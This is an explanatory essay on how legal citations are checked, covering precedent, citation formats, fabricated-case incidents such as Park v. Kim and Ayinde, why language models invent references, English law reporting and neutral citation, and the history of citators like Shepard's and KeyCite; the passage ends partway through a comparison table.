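# What legal citation checking can teach about grounding AI claims in sources

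## What a legal citation claims and how it can be checked

A legal citation is a short, standardised reference to a source of law, such as a court decision or a statute. Lawyers include citations in court filings, and judges include them in judgments, so that readers can find the source and check whether it supports what the writer says. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, past decisions are part of the law, and lawyers there have built publications, indexes and professional rules for checking citations to them. More people have become interested in citation checking since chatbots began to answer questions with references attached. Some of those references lead to no real document, and others lead to one that does not say what the chatbot reported. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that invented cases were rare in court papers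 before chatbots, and counts more than 1,000 filings that contain them.

### How precedent works

Lawyers call the source behind a legal argument an authority. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must or may follow, and it comes from a case in which the parties disagreed about the law. Most cases produce no precedent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, the parties usually agree on the law and dispute the facts, so the court only has to decide whose account to believe.

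Whether a later court must follow a precedent, or merely may, depends mostly on how the two courts rank. In *Willers v Joyce*, Lord Neuberger (2016), then president of the UK Supreme Court, described the English hierarchy. High Court decisions bind circuit judges, Court of Appeal decisions bind both circuit judges and the High Court, and decisions of the Supreme Court (the House of Lords until 2009) bind all of them. These decisions are binding authority. A decision from a lower court or another country is persuasive authority, which a judge may adopt or reject. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own earlier decisions, with limited exceptions, such as when two of them conflict and it may choose between them. A High Court judge is free in principle to depart from another High Court judge's ruling, but needs a powerful reason.

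In the American federal courts, whether a ruling is binding also depends on geography. Judge Alex Kozinski (2001), in *Hart v. Massanari*, explained that a federal court of appeals ruling binds the courts in its own circuit, usually a group of states, but not courts elsewhere. Trial court rulings do not bind any later court. By Kozinski's figures, the courts of appeals also decided almost four-fifths of their cases in a form that set no binding precedent.

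When a precedent is binding, a judge must apply it even if convinced that it is mistaken, until a court with the power to overrule it does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this practical authority. Roughly, the law is what the court stated because the court stated it. Under theoretical authority, by contrast, an earlier decision is only good evidence of the right answer. A web page or journal article cited in a chatbot's answer has theoretical authority at most, because publishing a claim does not make it true.

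Only the holding of a judgment binds later courts. The holding is the rule the court had to lay down to decide the case before it. Anything else the judge says about the law is a passing remark, or *obiter dictum*. This makes citations harder to check, because judges rarely mark the holding, and even when they state it, their exact wording does not bind. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. The holding could be a rule about drinks, about articles for human use, or about anything that can injure people if it is made carelessly. A lawyer who cites the case in a dispute over a collapsing ladder has to know which it is, and finding out requires reading the whole judgment. A later court may also distinguish the precedent,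 which means declining to follow it because the facts differ, as long as the narrower rule it adopts would have produced the same result in the earlier case.

### Two citations taken apart

American lawyers usually cite a decision by its place in a published series, called a reporter. Later opinions cite the Second Circuit's *Park v. Kim* (2024), about a lawyer who relied on an invented case, as "Park v. Kim, 91 F.4th 610, 615 (2d Cir. 2024)". English courts also give each judgment a neutral citation, an identifier that does not depend on any publisher. Neuberger cites the High Court's ruling in *Willers* as "[2015] EWHC 1315 (Ch), para 26".

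| Element | American citation | Neutral citation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Park v. Kim | Written beside the citation (Willers v Joyce) |
| Where the text is | 91 F.4th 610: volume 91 of the Federal Reporter, Fourth Series, starting at page 610 | 1315: the judgment's serial number for the year |
| Court | 2d Cir.: the federal court of appeals for the Second Circuit, which includes New York | EWHC (Ch): the High Court of England and Wales, Chancery Division |
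| Year | 2024 | 2015 |
| Pinpoint | 615, a page | Para 26, a paragraph |

The parties' names may not be enough to identify a judgment, even with the date. On 20 July 2016, the same nine judges of the UK Supreme Court gave two judgments in *Willers v Joyce*. *Willers v Joyce (No 1)* (2016), numbered [2016] UKSC 43, was about whether the claim could go ahead, and the second, [2016] UKSC 44, was about precedent.

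The pinpoint is the exact page or paragraph that a citation relies on, and part of checking it is mechanical. OpenJurist, an online collection of American decisions, lists *Park v. Kim* at page 610 of its volume and the next case at page 616, so a pinpoint outside that range must be wrong. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, cited page 615 for the *Park* court's decision to refer the lawyer to its disciplinary panel. A notice from the Southern District of New York cites page 614 for the same thing. Both pages are in range, so somebody has to open the volume to see which is better. Elrod's opinion, which ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 over false citations, also cites page 151 of a case that begins on page 443. Very simple software would have caught this error, presumably a slip for 451.

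### Six questions for a checker

A lawyer who puts a citation after a sentence makes several claims at once, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Does the source exist? In *Park v. Kim* the lawyer's reply brief cited only two court decisions, and the judges could not find one of them, "Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc." Failing to find a case is weaker evidence than finding it, since no database is complete. The court gave the lawyer a week to send a copy, and she could not.

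2. Do the name and the reference match? Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A checker who tested only whether the reference led somewhere would pass it.

3. Is the quotation there? Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces a filing that correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision from 2003, and attributed to it two sentences that it does not contain. In *Fletcher* the judges listed 16 fabricated quotations. The lawyer had pinned 15 of them on court decisions, four on a single Supreme Court case, and the last on her opponent's brief.

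4. Does the cited passage support the proposition? The lawyer in *Fletcher* cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a case in which an appeal court had reversed a penalty. The court in *Lewis* had affirmed it. Few failures are so stark, and trained people can disagree. Verma had three legal analysts judge the same ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs, and all three gave the same answer on nine of the first set and eight of the second.

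5. Is the source still good law, meaning that no court has reversed or overruled it, and no later law has superseded it, on the point cited? The House of Lords overruled the Court of Appeal's *New Bullas* decision in 2005, so a lawyer who relied on it today could have every detail right and the law wrong. The text of the old judgment gives no hint of this. Lawyers consult a citator, an index of later decisions that cite a case and what they did to it; the Jenkins Law Library's *Using Case Verification Citators* lists three commercial ones.

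6. Does it bind this court? *Park v. Kim* binds a federal trial judge in Manhattan. In Houston, which is in another circuit, it is only persuasive. The answer depends on the court that is reading as well as on the source, though a label can sometimes settle it: the Second Circuit's *Jobar Holding Corp. v. Halio* is a summary order, a short form of ruling, and a printed notice at its head warns that such orders have no precedential effect.

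In *Willers*, a citation could pass the first five tests and still fail the sixth. The claimant sought damages from someone he accused of maliciously bringing a civil case against him. One decision in his favour was *Crawford v Sagicor*, from the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories. The case was real, the reference was correct, anyone could quote it accurately, its reasoning supported his claim, and no court had overruled it. But the Privy Council is not a court of the United Kingdom, even though its judges are nearly always Supreme Court judges. The High Court judge was bound instead by an older House of Lords decision that went against him, and struck the claim out.

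On appeal, a majority of the Supreme Court let the claim proceed, but HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court clarifies status of Privy Council decisions* (2016) records that all nine judges agreed the High Court judge had been correct to follow the House of Lords. So the sixth question is separate from which case has the better reasoning. It also can't be automated with a table of courts alone, because Neuberger also created an exception. When the Privy Council decides a point of English law and finds an earlier English decision wrong, it may now expressly direct English courts to follow its own ruling. To know whether a Privy Council decision binds, a checker has to read it for that direction.

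Lawyers can cite a persuasive case, but they are wrong to present it as binding or to leave out a binding case on the other side.

### Why a language model can invent a reference

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step, without looking anything up. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on, where each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit an enormous body of existing writing.

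A language model easily learns the form of a legal citation, because the names, volume, reporter, page, court and year follow a very regular order. But the numbers are arbitrary, and no understanding of law would tell anyone that *Park v. Kim* begins on page 610. The model can reproduce the right numbers for a famous case because its training text repeats them often. When a case is obscure, or no case supports the proposition, the model still produces the names and numbers that are most probable, and the result looks like any other citation. Training that rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance makes this worse. The lawyer in *Park v. Kim* told the court that she had spent considerable time looking for a case on injured workers' wages, had found none, and had then asked ChatGPT, which suggested one.

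Plausible but false output is usually called hallucination. A hallucinated citation can be fabricated, meaning the source does not exist, or it can misrepresent authority, meaning the source is real but does not say what the writer cites it for. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case or if its name and reference did not match. The rate fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are minimums because the count excludes misrepresented authority. Elrod observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases.

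Retrieval-augmented generation first searches a collection, such as a database of judgments or the open web, for passages that bear on the user's question. It then gives the model those passages, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model still predicts tokens, but it is now likely to copy the correct name and number because they are in its input. Verma credits retrieval, together with database lookups and self-correction by AI agents, with making fabrications less frequent. Retrieval helps much less with the later questions on the list. The search may return a case that a higher court has overruled, one from the wrong circuit, or one that discusses the right subject but decides something else. The model can also misstate a passage that is in its input.

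Attribution means linking a statement in an AI answer to the source that is supposed to support it. In some systems the model writes the links as it generates the answer, while others find a source for each sentence afterwards. Either way, the link is a claim of support that a reader has to check. A link to the top of a long web page is like a legal citation without a pinpoint. Liu and colleagues mention a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer in 2024 that it would disregard case citations lacking one.

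### Where the checks come from

Kozinski argued that binding precedent, the rule that courts must follow earlier decisions, could develop only once there was a hierarchy of appeal courts with clear lines of authority to enforce it, and reports good enough for later judges to know precisely what earlier ones had said. In his account, neither England nor America met these conditions before the nineteenth century.

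Some citation checks are possible because of how the legal record is designed, and others happen because somebody has to answer for errors. A unique number, a numbered paragraph or a notice at the head of an order lets any person or program catch certain errors easily. Accountability gives lawyers a reason to check the rest. The Second Circuit held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid, and it referred the lawyer who had not done so to its disciplinary panel. The builders of AI systems can copy numbered paragraphs, but it is much less clear whether they can copy the pressure on a lawyer to read the case, since a chatbot has no licence to lose. How far AI citations can become as reliable as legal ones therefore depends on which checks come from the record and which come from making a person answer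 for mistakes.

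## How English law reports and neutral citation made judgments findable

For most of the history of the common law, English courts did not publish their own judgments. A lawyer who wanted to cite a decision had to rely on notes someone had taken in court. The legal profession took over the reporting in 1865, the courts began to number their judgments in 2001, and the National Archives opened a free public database of them in 2022. Anyone can now check within minutes whether a recent English judgment exists. The check is much less reliable for older judgments and for some courts because of how the collections were assembled.

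### When a report was as good as its reporter

The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR) is the charity that produces England's official Law Reports. ICLR's *History* begins with the Year Books, notes of cases that apprentices to the law wrote in Anglo-Norman between 1285 and 1537. By the sixteenth century, individual reporters were publishing volumes under their own names. Lawyers now call these volumes the nominate reports. A citation to one abbreviates the reporter's name, so "2 Camp 317" means page 317 of the second volume by John Campbell.

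*The birth of law reporting*, by Victoria Barnes, describes how these reporters worked. Barristers took notes by hand in court and later worked them up into a report, and nobody formally checked the result. Lawyers also picked up cases from newspapers, digests and the manuscripts they traded among themselves, so how much law a barrister knew depended partly on his contacts.

Law students still study *Stilk v Myrick*, which the King's Bench decided in December 1809. A seaman had signed on for a voyage from London to the Baltic and back at £5 a month. Two of the crew deserted, and the captain could not replace them at Cronstadt. He promised to divide their wages among the rest if he could not find two men at Gothenburg either. He found nobody, the crew worked the ship home, and the seaman sued for his share and lost. In Campbell's report, the judge, Lord Ellenborough, doubted that public policy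 was the right ground and held the promise "void for want of consideration", meaning that the crew had given nothing new in return for it. They had already undertaken to do everything they could in any emergency of the voyage.

Isaac Espinasse, who also reported the case, was well placed to hear it because he was one of the seaman's two barristers. Yet his report, as Luther (1999) describes it in *Campbell, Espinasse and the sailors*, appears to base the decision on public policy, specifically the worry that sailors might let a ship sink unless the captain agreed to pay them more.

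The two reports give *Stilk* different holdings. One rests on public policy, which might reach no further than ships at sea, and the other on consideration, which applies to every contract. In *Williams v Roffey* (1989), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether *Stilk* applied to a carpenter who had agreed to work on 27 flats for £20,000, got into financial difficulty, and was then promised another £10,300 to finish the job. Lord Justice Glidewell treated public policy as counsel's argument and quoted Campbell's text as Ellenborough's judgment. The carpenter won because the court found that the builders had gained a practical benefit from their promise. But the court took the words of a 180-year-old decision from one of two barristers who disagreed about it. Barnes says the two accounts cannot both be true. Luther searched the Public Record Office for a record of the case and found none,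 so probably no surviving evidence can show which account is right.

Judges dealt with this by weighing the reporter as well as the case. *Stilk* was a ruling at *nisi prius*, a trial before one judge and a jury, and such rulings already had low standing. According to *The Origin and Effect of the Nisi Prius Reports*, Ellenborough got through an average of at least eleven trials a day in 1812. Lawyers generally considered Campbell the best trial reporter, while criticism by Victorian judges destroyed Espinasse's reputation. Two jokes about Espinasse still circulate. In one, a judge says that he heard half of what went on in court and reported the other half. In the other, a judge declines to listen to Espinasse "or any other ass". Luther could not trace either joke back before the 1930s, so the best-known evidence against Espinasse may be unreliable.

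Campbell's faults were harder to see. He was a struggling young barrister who hoped that reporting would get him noticed, and he left out rulings he considered bad law. He later joked that he had a drawerful of bad Ellenborough law, and the chief justice of another court supposedly remarked that Ellenborough's rulings, as Campbell reported them, were "uniformly right". Even if every report had been accurate, the collection would still have misled readers about the judge. But Campbell did print the names of the attorneys in each case so that, he explained, anyone who doubted a report would know whom to ask for the papers, though other barristers thought he was touting for work.

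Relying on a reporter's reputation fails when people forget it. A later reprint, the English Reports, put Campbell and Espinasse into the same volume, number 170, and left out their prefaces, so a citation to "170 ER" alone does not identify the reporter. *The Origin and Effect of the Nisi Prius Reports* traces what happened to Espinasse's report of one ruling, *Norman v Cole* (1800). Someone had paid £30 for a man to use his influence to get a condemned prisoner pardoned, and sued to get the money back. Lord Eldon threw the claim out at the start of the trial, without mentioning earlier cases that had upheld similar bargains. An American law reporter wrote in 1840 that the ruling had no authority, an English judge doubted it in 1870, and then nobody cited it for nearly fifty years. In 1918 a judge who had not heard about the contrary cases applied it, without caution about its source, to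 a commission for arranging a Treasury loan, and judges have been working around the result ever since.

### The profession takes over the reports

In 1849 the Law Amendment Society complained that nobody officially published the court decisions that made up the common law. W. T. S. Daniel, a senior barrister, wrote to the Solicitor-General in 1863 to complain that lawyers had to deal with sixteen authorised series of reports, which were expensive, long-winded and late. ICLR's *Lindley then and now* quotes his explanation that the reports were so long because publishers feared losing sales if they left out cases their rivals had printed, even those with no value as precedents. Reporting could pay very well, and two King's Bench reporters of the 1820s earned as much as £2,000 a volume.

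The main grievance seems to have been missing reports rather than inaccurate ones. Barnes argues that lawyers could tolerate bad reporters because they knew which ones to avoid. They could do much less about cases that nobody had reported. Whether a decision was printed depended on whether a lawyer happened to be in the room taking notes, so important decisions could be lost.

A general meeting of the Bar at Lincoln's Inn adopted a new scheme for law reporting in November 1864, and the Council of Law Reporting began work the next year. Its members came from the Inns of Court (the barristers' societies) and the solicitors' Law Society. In its founding document, the council promised reports "at a moderate price, and under gratuitous professional control". "Gratuitous" here means unpaid, so the supervisors did not profit from longer reports. The first volumes appeared in 1866, and more than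 400 subscribers paid five guineas (£5.25) a year. Thirty years earlier, the Attorney-General had been spending £30 a year buying and binding law reports.

Daniel had sent the Solicitor-General a paper by another barrister, Nathaniel Lindley, on which cases a reporter should select. Lindley wanted reporters to include every case that laid down, or seemed to lay down, a new principle or rule, and every case that materially changed an existing rule, helped settle a doubtful question or was unusually instructive. They were to leave out cases that had passed without discussion and were worthless as precedents, and those that largely repeated what was already in print. A good report would set out the essential facts, counsel's arguments, the grounds of the judgment and the court's order. Separating counsel's arguments from the court's grounds matters for a case like *Stilk*, where the dispute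 is about which reason the judge gave.

ICLR still selects cases by Lindley's criteria. For someone checking a citation, finding a case in the Law Reports is therefore very good evidence that it exists, because a professional reporter has prepared the text and an editor has thought it worth citing. Its absence is little evidence that it doesn't exist, since the most likely explanation is that the case was routine.

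The courts also gave lawyers a reason to use these reports, through a rule the Council could not have imposed by itself. The High Court and the Court of Appeal require lawyers to cite a case from the official Law Reports if it is reported there, and allow other series only if it is not.

### January 2001: the court numbers its own judgments

By the end of the twentieth century, a single judgment could have many references. One printout of *Williams v Roffey* lists eight at the top of each page, including [1991] 1 QB 1, [1990] 1 All ER 512 and 48 BLR 69. Each comes from a different publisher's product, with its own page numbers and sometimes its own year. A reader who had only one series could not easily find a passage cited by its page number in another. A judgment that no publisher had printed had no reference at all, even if it was on the internet.

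In March 2000 the British and Irish Legal Education Technology Association (BILETA) brought judges, reporters, academics and publishers together in Edinburgh to work on this. Their resolution, in BILETA's *Citations and Access to Judgments*, asked courts to identify each judgment by year, court and serial number, and to number its paragraphs. It also suggested that courts keep a registry of final approved texts, because several versions of a judgment may circulate and only the last is valid.

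The English courts adopted most of this ten months later, in a practice direction of 11 January 2001, which the Law Society Gazette's *Practice directions* reproduces in full. It applied at first to the Court of Appeal and the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that reviews decisions by public bodies. The official shorthand writers were to give every approved judgment a unique number. Judgments throughout the High Court and Court of Appeal would have numbered paragraphs and no page numbers. If several judges gave judgments in one case, the paragraph numbers would continue from one judge to the next, so there could be only one paragraph 59. The direction's example is "Smith v Jones [2001] EWCA Civ 10 at [59]", meaning paragraph 59 of the tenth judgment of 2001 from the Court of Appeal's civil division.

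The drafters gave web publication as their main reason. Page numbers depend on layout, and a web page has no fixed layout. Paragraph numbers survive copying if nobody changes them, and the direction requires every later version of a judgment to keep the ones the court assigned. It also requires judges citing a numbered judgment to give its neutral citation at least once, before any law report references.

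The new references were neutral between publishers because, as ICLR's *Neutral Citation* explains, they do not depend on any reporter having selected or edited the text. The Inner Temple Library, which serves one of the Inns of Court, warns that a neutral citation identifies the judgment and not any particular report of it, so a lawyer who needs the version in the Law Reports has to search further. Under the direction, lawyers could now bring electronic copies of law reports to court, but in case of doubt the judges would normally go by the printed text.

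Once judgments were easier to find, lawyers could cite far more of them, and judges then had to read what the lawyers cited. On 9 April 2001 the Lord Chief Justice issued a second direction, the *Practice Direction on the Citation of Authorities*, which covered all courts except the criminal ones. Lawyers could no longer cite certain classes of judgment. These included decisions on whether to allow an appeal to go ahead, unless the court had certified that lawyers could cite the decision, as the Court of Appeal did in a 2005 case. Advocates also had to state the proposition of law that each case supported, identify the relevant parts of the judgment, and certify that they had complied.

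The duty to state the proposition may be the most useful of these rules for a checker. A bare citation after a long paragraph leaves the reader to guess which claim it is meant to support. Once the advocate has written down the proposition and pointed to paragraph 59, an opponent can compare the two without searching the whole case, though the comparison still takes judgment.

Lawyers did not always follow the practice directions. In 2003 the Court of Appeal fiercely criticised a firm of solicitors for ignoring them and not using the proper law report references, which had badly hampered the court at the hearing.

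### Looking up El Gendi

The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) shows what a neutral citation lets a checker do. A barrister for a homeless man had argued that his council was obliged to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. In support she cited a High Court case that someone called El Gendi had supposedly brought against Camden council, and gave its reference as [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). The council's solicitor could not find that case or four others in the same document. (What the courts did about it belongs with the rules on lawyers' responsibility for citations.)

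The number [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) belongs to *R (Preservation and Promotion of the Arts Ltd) v Greater Manchester Magistrates' Court*, which concerns a charity's liability for business rates, a tax on commercial property, and has nothing to do with housing. The court gives each number to only one judgment, so no case called El Gendi can have this one. That conclusion holds even if the database is incomplete, because the searcher has found a different judgment under the number cited for El Gendi.

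The existence of a judgment with the cited number is little evidence that a citation is correct. Courts number their judgments in sequence, so almost any number below the last one of the year belongs to some case. If a person or a language model makes up a plausible neutral citation, it will usually match a real judgment by accident, so a checker has to compare the case names as well.

A mismatch could also be an honest slip, with the right case under the wrong number, so the next step is to search for the name. The High Court reported that there was no case called El Gendi in the National Archives "or anywhere else". The barrister said that she had made a slip and had meant a 2009 case called *Kelly*. Her side compared the mistake to a wrong label on a tin that holds the right product. But *Kelly* had a different claimant, council, year and number, and she accepted that it was about a different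 subsection of the Housing Act. The judges said that her claim to have intended other authorities was not credible if taken literally.

Searching for the name has become slightly harder since then. The barrister's solicitors searched the internet for the five cases and found them only in the first judge's ruling about them and in news reports of that ruling. The courts have now published at least two genuine judgments that contain the words "El Gendi", in which they explain that the case is not real. Software needs to look for a judgment with that title, because a search of the full text will also return judgments that only mention it.

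The lookup also doesn't check whether the law is stated correctly. The same document stated that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, whereas under the section the council "may" do so. If the barrister had cited a real case for that sentence, with the right name and number, a lookup would have confirmed that the case existed, but the sentence would still have been wrong.

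### What a missing judgment proves

Unlike the search for the number, the search for the name relies on finding nothing, so how much it proves depends on how much of the law the database holds.

Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 citations, 100 of them to cases that do not exist, and that a checker searches for each one in a database that holds 90% of real judgments. The checker finds none of the 100 fabricated cases but also misses 990 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 9% of the citations it cannot find are fabricated. If the database holds 99.9% of real judgments, the checker misses only about ten real cases, and the figure rises to 91%. In general, if f is the share of citations that are fabricated and c is the share of real judgments that the database holds, a citation that the checker cannot find is fabricated with probability f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c)). A search that finds nothing proves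 that the citation is fabricated only if c equals 1 and the search never misses a judgment that is in the database.

A register here means a collection intended to hold everything of a certain kind. The nominate reports were nothing like a register, and the Law Reports leave cases out on purpose. The neutral citation series comes close, but only for some courts and years. It has no official numbers from before 2001. The numbering reached the rest of the High Court in London in January 2002, and under that year's direction High Court judges sitting elsewhere "may" have numbers for their judgments. The series covers only approved judgments, so a real ruling can lack a number if the judge gave it aloud and nobody wrote it up. If a checker cannot find a Court of Appeal judgment from 2015, something is probably wrong with the citation, but failing to find a county court ruling from 1995 is almost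 no evidence of an error.

Serial numbers make some of these gaps visible. If a database holds judgments 2434 and 2436 but not 2435, whoever runs it knows that 2435 exists or once did. The open web has no such sequence, so a missing page leaves no visible gap. When a reader cannot find a page that a chatbot cited, the page may never have existed, or its owner may have moved or deleted it, and the reader has no list to check.

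The British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII), a charity that publishes judgments free online, has unofficially filled in some of the missing numbers. Its number for *Stilk v Myrick* is [1809] EWHC KB J58. The page is headed as a High Court judgment, although Parliament did not create that court until the 1870s, and the text is Campbell's. Someone who looked up the number would find a judgment with an official-looking reference and no sign that Espinasse had reported the case differently. An identifier can show which document a lawyer means even if the document is inaccurate.

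For new judgments, the National Archives database largely provides the registry that the Edinburgh workshop wanted. The *Ayinde* judgment bears a note that the court handed it down "by release to The National Archives". Handing down a judgment this way also deposits it, so nobody has to remember to file it afterwards. The database is also free, and the High Court gave that some weight. It accepted that the barrister might have had no textbooks or paid databases in chambers, but thought this little excuse when she could have searched the National Archives website or gone to the library of her Inn.

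### Who issues the numbers in Canada and the United States

Canadian courts number their judgments similarly. The Supreme Court of Canada uses the year, the letters SCC and a serial number, and British Columbia's Court of Appeal uses BCCA. Canada's law societies, which regulate lawyers, fund the non-profit Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), whose website publishes the judgments for free. CanLII also assigns its own numbers to decisions that the court hasn't numbered. Its coverage of older cases varies by court, so the caution about failed searches applies there too, but anyone can usually find a recent judgment from its citation alone.

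In the United States, the reference often comes from a company. Thomson Reuters publishes the Federal Reporter, so the "91 F.4th 610" in the citation of *Park v. Kim* is a volume and page of a commercial product. Some state courts issue neutral citations, and every court gives its cases docket numbers, but a docket number identifies a lawsuit, which may produce dozens of rulings. For decisions that appear in no printed reporter, lawyers commonly rely on numbers from Westlaw, the same company's subscription database.

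Liu and colleagues describe an American counterpart of El Gendi involving one of these numbers. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.", supposedly a 2019 decision of a state appeal court, as 2019 WL 1396975. Westlaw had given that number to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. As in El Gendi, a reader can check the citation by looking up the number and comparing the case names, but here the list of numbers belongs to a business that charges for access.

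The non-profit Free Law Project runs a free American collection, CourtListener, but Liu and colleagues also used Westlaw to verify their citations. They attribute some of their checking software's failures to the lack of easily accessible public data on citations and page numbers. People without lawyers usually don't subscribe to the commercial databases. The High Court could tell a barrister that a free search would have exposed her citation, but an American court cannot always say the same to someone representing himself.

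## How Shepard's and KeyCite record whether a case still stands

The text of a judgment doesn't change when a later court overrules it, so lawyers use a citator to check whether it is still good law. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and records the treatment, meaning what each decision did to the earlier one. The two citators that dominate American practice are Shepard's, which belongs to LexisNexis, and KeyCite, which Thomson Reuters runs on Westlaw. A 2018 comparison found that each had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments in the study's sample.

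### From a table of overruled cases to gummed slips

*Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) traces the first legal citation index to an embarrassment in court. In the early nineteenth century Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Gray, Maine, relied on an English decision that seemed to settle his case, but the judges told him that a later court had overruled it. Greenleaf set out to learn which reported cases were no longer good authority, and in 1821 he published a list of about 600 that courts had overruled, doubted or limited. The book had blank pages between the printed ones so that owners could add to it. By the third edition, in 1840, the list had grown to 3,000 cases.

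Joseph Story, the Supreme Court justice who sat on circuit in Maine, sent Greenleaf lists of his own and warned him that the work was hard because courts do not always overrule a case outright. They may attack it on a single point, or discuss it at length while "intimating doubt of it" in remarks that are hard to separate from the rest. A year earlier, Story had suggested that a digest of Supreme Court cases should print a letter beside each weakened case, such as D for doubted and O for overruled. Modern treatment labels do the same job. Greenleaf's critics complained that he often failed to say which point in a case the later court had rejected.

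Samuel Linn, who indexed the Pennsylvania cases in 1857, explained that lawyers needed such a book because they could trace a principle backwards through the citations in a judgment, but not forwards. As he put it, "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence". Linn listed the exact pages on which later cases cited each earlier one, and he quoted what the court had said when a citation was damaging. He called a case overruled only if the court had used that word, although he knew that courts had in effect overruled many others. Shepard's later adopted a similar policy. Ogden noted that as late as 1993 it did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled.

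Frank Shepard was a law-book salesman in Chicago with no legal training. His company said he began in 1873, and Citeblog's *The Complex Relationship between Citations and Citators* (2015) repeats that date, but Ogden found evidence for 1875, when a Chicago legal newspaper announced that he was taking charge of a new bookselling office. George Wendling had published a citation index for Illinois in 1874, through the firm that then employed Shepard, so LexisNexis is generous in crediting Shepard, in *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, with inventing the first product of its kind.

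Shepard printed columns of numbers on gummed paper, and owners of case reports cut out the numbers for each case and stuck them in the margin beside it. The slips gave the volume and page of each later case that cited the earlier one, but not how it had treated the earlier one, so a lawyer had to look up every entry. Competitors gave more information. Robert Desty's index of federal citations (1878) used thirteen letter codes to show how later cases had treated earlier ones. In the 1890s, A. C. King and H. B. Leonard, two lawyers in Dublin, Texas, added small raised numbers to show which point of law the later court had cited.

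Ogden attributes Shepard's success to keeping his citations current. Most of his rivals compiled one volume and moved on to other work, so their books began to go out of date with the next reported decision. Shepard issued supplements and planned to cover every state. After he died in 1900, his company replaced the slips with bound volumes, and by 1903 it had adopted the letters and point numbers that had made competing books better than his. A former vice-president of the company later proposed the same method for scientific papers, which led to the Science Citation Index.

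Courts gradually came to expect lawyers to check a citator. Jerry Giesler, later a famous defence lawyer, lost one of his early cases because he relied on a decision that a higher court had reversed. The judge called him in and told him always to "Shepardize" his cases, a word Giesler had never heard. He later kept two sets of Shepard's, one in the office and one at home.

Shepard's went online through Westlaw in 1980 and soon after through Westlaw's rival, Lexis. Westlaw launched its own citator, KeyCite, in 1997, according to Emory Libraries, and Bloomberg Law later built a third, BCite.

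### How a new decision becomes a warning

A citator's publisher records whether a case still stands in several steps, each of which can fail separately. It collects new decisions, extracts their citations, and labels how each decision treated the cases it cites. It then attaches each label to the older case and the point of law concerned, and shows a signal beside that case.

A citator can report only what appears in the decisions it collects. The printed Shepard's volumes left out decisions that had no print citation. Online databases hold many of these, including "unpublished" rulings, which do not bind later courts but may still be cited by lawyers as persuasive.

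Extracting citations is harder when one case has several identifiers. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Curvin v. Colvin*, a Social Security case, on 11 February 2015. The case received its printed citation, 778 F.3d 645, a month and a half later. By then at least eight trial court rulings had cited it by its docket number or a Westlaw number. As Citeblog explains, Westlaw and Lexis add their own numbers to such citations and record which numbers belong to the same case, so their lists of citing cases included the early rulings. Google Scholar and two cheaper services, Fastcase and Casemaker, missed those rulings because they matched only the printed volume and page. A court can avoid most of this trouble by assigning its own citation when it releases a decision. The Oklahoma Supreme Court released *Manley v. Brown* as 1999 OK 79, and a plain search for those characters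 finds every later case that uses them.

Labelling takes legal judgment. Demir and Canbaz, two computer scientists whose experiment comes later in this section, cite a LexisNexis document that sets out a 29-step editorial process for Shepard's, with lawyers as editors. Shepard's also defines its labels, which Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, reproduces:

- "Criticized by" means that the later court disagrees with the reasoning or result, though it may have no power to change the case's authority.
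- "Distinguished by" means that the facts differ or call for a different application of the law.
- "Overruled in part by" means that the same court has expressly nullified one or more parts of the decision.
- "Questioned by" means that the later opinion doubts the case because of something that has happened since, such as an overruling or a new statute.

KeyCite takes its phrases from the language of the opinions. When Kirschenfeld studied it in 2015, it had no published definitions for them. He counted 57 phrases among 227 cases with the same yellow flag. Lawyers had to decide for themselves whether "declined to extend" was worse than "called into doubt."

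Editors attach a label to a point of law using headnotes, the short numbered summaries that publishers print above an opinion, usually one for each point the opinion decides. The editor matches the passage in the new decision to a headnote of the old case. In 1992 a Shepard's executive told Ogden that entries lagged because, before matching, the company had to wait for West, another publisher, to supply a version of the new case with headnotes, usually about three months after the decision.

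Lawyers see the signal first. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) compares the signals on the same 1,000 cases, found by searching for decisions about the admissibility of evidence.

| Signal | Meaning | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer good law | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Orange | Validity questioned | 0.8% | – |
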